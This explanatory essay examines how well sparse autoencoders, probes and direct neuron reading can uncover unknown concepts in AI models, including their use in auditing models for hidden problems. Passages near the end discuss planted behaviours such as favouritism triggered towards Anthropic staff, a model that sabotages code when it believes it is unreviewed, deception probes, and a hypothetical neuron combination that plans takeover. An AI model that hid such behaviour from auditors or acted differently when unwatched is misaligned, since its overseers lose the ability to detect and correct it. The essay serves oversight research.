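For Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from across the tree of life, the developers reported features for the boundaries between coding and non-coding segments of genes, and for viral DNA inserted into bacterial genomes. The viral feature was also active on the short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store as a record of past infections. Biologists already knew of this link, but nobody had labelled it for the model.

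The evidence for the features in all three projects is computational. A protein feature that matches no known annotation remains a hypothesis until someone changes the relevant part of the protein in a laboratory and measures the effect.

### Chess concepts from a labelled method

The chess concepts that Schut and colleagues extracted from AlphaZero have better support as new knowledge, since four grandmasters studied them and improved. But they are awkward evidence for unsupervised tools, because the method that found them uses labels. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, describes it as linear probing. The researcher starts from a position and generates one sequence of positions that follows from strong play and others that follow from weaker play. The researcher then trains a linear probe to tell from the network's activations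 whether a position came from the strong sequence or a weaker one.

The labels "strong" and "weak" come from the program's own search for good moves, so no one has to name a concept. The probe's direction represents whatever distinguishes the better plan, and people have to work out from examples what that is. The probe that picked up ChatGPT's punctuation worked the same way.

The chess result counts against the claim that only unsupervised tools can discover concepts. It is compatible with Peng and colleagues' weaker claim that other methods are less equipped to list unknown concepts, because someone still has to think of a contrast worth studying. In chess, better versus worse play is an obvious choice, and the program can generate as many examples as needed. An auditor who doesn't know what is wrong with a chatbot has no equally obvious contrast.

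Poupart tried to do the same with an SAE, using Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. He divided the SAE's features into those that the strong and weak continuations share and those that should differ between them. He then tested how well a probe could tell strong positions from weak ones using each group. The F1 score, which combines the share of strong positions the probe finds with the share of its "strong" labels that are correct, was 0.57 for the features that should differ and 0.54 for the shared ones. Guessing would score about 0.5 if the two kinds of position were equally common, so neither group captured much of what makes a plan good.

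The two features that Poupart presents in detail seem to concern the protection of pieces and threats by rooks, which any club player would recognise. He picked them by hand from an exploratory project, and his program and resources differed from those of Schut and colleagues, so the results don't allow a fair comparison of the methods. A direct comparison would require training an SAE on the same AlphaZero activations and asking grandmasters to study positions from both sets of concepts.

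## How far a discovered feature can be trusted

Poupart's features barely separated strong chess positions from weak ones, perhaps because the program didn't store plans as single directions or because the sparse autoencoder (SAE) missed them. Researchers can't tell which from a single dictionary of features, so they have tested SAEs themselves, for instance by training the same one twice or by building artificial data whose concepts they know.

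### The same data, a different dictionary

Fitting a probe twice to the same labelled examples gives essentially the same probe, because its training problem is convex. SAE training has many local minima, and the random starting weights influence which one it reaches. Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured this effect in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the starting weights.

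An algorithm then paired each feature of one SAE with a feature of the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). By this test, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%.

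Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of each SAE's features had no match in any of the other eight. In total, more than 100,000 features appeared in only one SAE, three times the number of features in any single SAE. Some of these may be slightly different versions of the same concept, but others had good names and no close counterpart. For example, one was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the nearest feature in the SAE it was compared with was active on stray characters inside longer words.

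Agreement between SAEs depends on how researchers train them. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than those that keep only the K largest values, and longer training increased agreement. Larger dictionaries agreed less, which is a problem because people train them hoping to find rare concepts.

A researcher can't treat one dictionary as a list of what a model contains, and an auditor who trains only one SAE may miss what a second would have found.

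### Common concepts come back

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic. Peng also led the paper that defends SAEs as discovery tools. They assume a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every representation is exactly a sum of a few directions from one large fixed set. They then prove that an SAE too small to hold the whole set should still recover the most common members, provided that it has about the right number of active features and trains well. If p is the share of texts that contain a concept, and T(m) is the sum of those shares over all concepts outside the m most common, an SAE with m features recovers the concept whenever

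p ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m.

Tests of the theory used two models that turn whole texts into embeddings, with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the directions in a 4,096-feature SAE had a match in all five larger SAEs. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. Principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which data vary most, usually shared about 1% and never more than 15%.

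Both studies used a 0.7 threshold, and their results conflict less than they seem to. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg checked whether features from small dictionaries, which mostly hold common concepts, reappeared in larger ones. In both studies, features that recurred tended to be active more often, though Paulo and Belrose found exceptions. The inputs also differed, since one study used embeddings of whole texts and the other mostly used activations at single tokens.

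This is less reassuring for discovery, because people are most likely to know the common concepts already. If the prevalence of concepts follows a power law with exponent 1.5, an SAE must be eight times as large for the theorem to guarantee twice as many concepts. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more concepts than the theorem guarantees, but rare concepts are still the last to be recovered.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found the same bias in artificial activations built from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. On average, 20 directions were active at a time, and some were thousands of times more common than others. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, which researchers would usually consider a respectable score. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them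 common. The fourth, which keeps the K largest values, recovered 43%. When every direction was equally common, the fourth design recovered 99.9%, so in that version at least, the activations contained enough information to recover nearly all the directions.

### Features that miss their own cases

A feature can have an accurate name and still be inactive on inputs it should cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied this with the first letters of words, where the correct labels are known. One Gemma Scope SAE had a feature for words beginning with S that did well overall, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short". A feature for the word "short" was active instead, and its direction had a component along the "starts with S" direction. The model used that component to name the word's first letter.

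The sparsity penalty can train a feature to stay off for some inputs that contain its concept. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and the word "short" carries both at strength 1. Two separate features would each be active at strength 1, for a total of 2 under the L1 penalty. A single feature pointing halfway between them rebuilds the same activation at strength 1.41, so the penalty is lower if the S feature stays off for "short". Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, and it can occur whenever one concept always accompanies another. In a toy example with four concepts, their SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared once one concept occurred only alongside another.

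They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. The problem may be partly fixable. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg found that recovery of the prefix "a" got worse as their SAEs grew, then improved again at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when they let more features be active at once in the smaller SAEs.

Chanin and colleagues could see the gap because they had a list of words beginning with S and a probe trained on it. The feature's strongest examples would not have revealed the gap. No such list exists for a concept that nobody has labelled. A feature named for deception might not activate on one kind of deception, and someone using it to search transcripts would miss those cases without knowing.

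### Concepts with the wrong shape

Some concepts can't have a feature of their own in a given SAE design. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* that a standard ReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it suits concepts that such a boundary can separate from the rest. SAEs that keep only the K largest values instead suit concepts that lie in different directions from the origin.

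Three concepts could have activations that cluster at distances 1, 2 and 3 from the origin, all in the same direction. Any flat boundary that includes the middle cluster also includes one of the others. A feature defined by a flat boundary or by direction alone therefore can't respond only to the middle concept.

In tests on artificial clusters, ReLU features did poorly on a concept that no straight line could separate. The K-largest design struggled when concepts needed different numbers of dimensions, because K is fixed. Similar limitations appeared in a small language model trained on formal languages and in an image model. Hindupur and colleagues built an alternative, SpaDE, whose features respond to distance from learned reference points, and it did better on these tests. They doubt that any one design will suit every setting unless researchers build in what they know about the data.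 That is hard to do when searching for unknown concepts, because their shape is also unknown, but running several designs would help.

A linear probe also draws a flat boundary, so it would fail on the middle cluster too. But the researcher would see its poor score on labelled examples and could then try a nonlinear classifier.

### Good scores from random networks

Features from an untrained network can score well on automatic naming, so a high score does not show that a feature is real. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. They had a language model name 100 features from each SAE and scored the names by fuzzing. For the larger models, the random copies often scored about as well as the trained ones. In a control, they replaced every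 token's embedding with fresh noise, and scores fell almost to chance.

The scores on random copies probably reflect regularities in the text, since a random network still gives the same word similar numbers each time. Features in the random copies mostly followed one or a few tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers covered a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract concepts, but the naming score did not reflect this difference. According to a comment on the forum question *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, some interpretability researchers accept the finding but attribute part of it to the naming procedure.

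Korznikov and colleagues put the randomness into the SAE instead. In their most successful baseline, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. This baseline scored about the same as ordinary SAEs on naming (0.87 against 0.90) and on a test of editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it says Parisians speak (0.73 against 0.72).

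This baseline is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of about 0.6 to a real concept, whereas two random directions in that model's activation space typically have about 0.02. Training does add something. With the directions completely fixed, the variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and editing was clearly worse. With random encoder weights, which largely determine when each feature is active, only about 30% of features had naming scores above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

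The criticism matters more for auditing a model than for studying a collection of texts. If a feature from a random network leads researchers to suspect that surprising headlines get more clicks, they can test that on the headlines. But an auditor wants to know what the model has learned, and a high naming score may show only that the text contains a pattern.

### What a clean audit shows

An audit with an unsupervised tool catches a problem only if the dictionary has a feature for it, the test inputs activate that feature, the feature's name reflects the problem, and someone notices the name. If each of these four conditions holds 80% of the time, independently of the others, the audit catches 41% of problems. If each holds half the time, the audit catches 6%.

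Suppose one model in ten has a serious hidden problem, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit catches a fraction r of problems, the chance that a model has one after a clean result is

0.1 × (1 − r) / (1 − 0.1 × r)

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a problem before an audit. After a clean result, that chance falls to about 0.6% if the audit catches 95% of problems, 6% if it catches 41%, and about 9% if it catches 6%. For unknown problems, nobody knows what share an audit catches, so a clean result could leave the chance almost anywhere in this range.

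With a probe, researchers can measure r. The probe in *AgentDecept*, for instance, missed about 43% of false claims at the looser of its two thresholds. That estimate covers only false claims and may not hold for other kinds of input. But a developer knows roughly how large the gap is for the concept the probe was trained on, and can collect more labels to measure it better.

Researchers plant behaviours in models to try to estimate r for audits. If narrow training makes planted behaviours easier to find than natural ones, even the low success rates in those games overestimate how often audits would find natural behaviours. A developer could also check how many of 100 labelled concepts have a usable feature in the dictionary, as Smith and colleagues in effect did for harmful intent. A dictionary that lacks many familiar concepts probably lacks unfamiliar ones as well.

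Even with a perfect dictionary, an audit can miss rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in one conversation in 100,000 and the auditors run 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that the behaviour never occurs. In that case, the audit will miss the problem unless something else in those conversations activates the relevant feature.

### When a suggestion is enough

Defenders of SAEs can reply that a suggested concept only needs to be worth checking. This is a good answer to much of the evidence above when checking is cheap, as it is with headlines, where a bad suggestion costs a few cents. Relabeling the texts makes up for cases that a feature missed through absorption, and it works even if nobody could reproduce the SAE. However, the reply doesn't address concepts that are never suggested.

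Checking a feature is harder when researchers can't produce the behaviour at will. Suppose a feature suggests that a model sabotages code when it believes nobody will review it. Labelling ordinary transcripts won't help if none of them contain sabotage, and a test that fails to trigger it may only have failed to convince the model that nobody was watching. Steering with the feature might produce sabotage, but only by pushing the model towards it. The auditor then has to rely on the feature itself, and needs to know whether its name is right and whether its failure to activate is evidence that the behaviour is absent. The measurements are least encouraging on these two questions.

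In AuditBench, the favouritism towards Anthropic's staff was rare in general conversation but easy to confirm once an agent had guessed the trigger. A tool that suggests triggers is therefore more useful for rare behaviour than one that suggests only a trait such as "favouritism". A developer with a million logged conversations could expect about ten cases of a one-in-100,000 behaviour, and could use a feature to choose which conversations to read. Absorption would again hide some of the cases, because the feature would be used as a detector.

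### Reading neurons without a dictionary

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers may not need a trained dictionary. Cammarata works at Goodfire, the company that trained the SAEs used in the Llama audits. He helped establish the view he now rejects, that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. A well-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects a V shape that both share. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars.

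In his account, a neuron starts with one job and gains related ones, a process he calls recursive generalisation. For example, one language-model neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each direction is called a pole. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for much larger models and promises details in a companion paper.

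The older GPT-2 XL allows a more direct comparison with past work. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of its neurons in 2023 and now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. The sampling error is only about four percentage points, but changing the definition of "one main meaning" could move the figure much further. Cammarata says his numbers depend on how far one looks into weak activations and what one counts as a single thing, and he calls the essay a working hypothesis. thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers it a solid contribution but warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable.

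IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, that several of its examples still look like mixtures, and that it is "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to Hindustan Times, he also worries that readable neurons would not guarantee a complete picture, because neurons act in combination. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one for socks. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which makes about 47 billion pairs and far more combinations of three or more.

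If Cammarata is right, the biggest gain for discovery would be a fixed list of neurons to examine. A network's neurons don't depend on the random seed of a second model, and reading them directly involves no reconstruction error. Auditors could also report what share of the neurons they don't understand. An audit that found no problem but left 3% of neurons unexplained would be easier to interpret than one that used a dictionary of unknown coverage, although combinations of neurons could still hide a problem.

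Features would still be hard to name accurately. Because Cammarata's own tools used only the preceding text, a neuron for the Titanic appeared to have unrelated functions, when it was often predicting the word "boat". If a neuron's main function is harmless, a worrying secondary one could easily go unnoticed in a list of short names. The same applies to feature 30277 in the Llama replication, whose main use was technical text.

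An auditor might not find a neuron for deception, either. Cammarata, as quoted by thezvi, expects deceptive behaviour to consist of smaller parts and suggests mapping the whole network before looking for it. He thinks each neuron researchers understand makes the others easier to explain, which could eventually answer Nanda's worry about combinations. A more immediate test would be to give an auditing agent the neuron descriptions instead of SAE features on AuditBench's 56 targets and see whether it does better than with chat alone.
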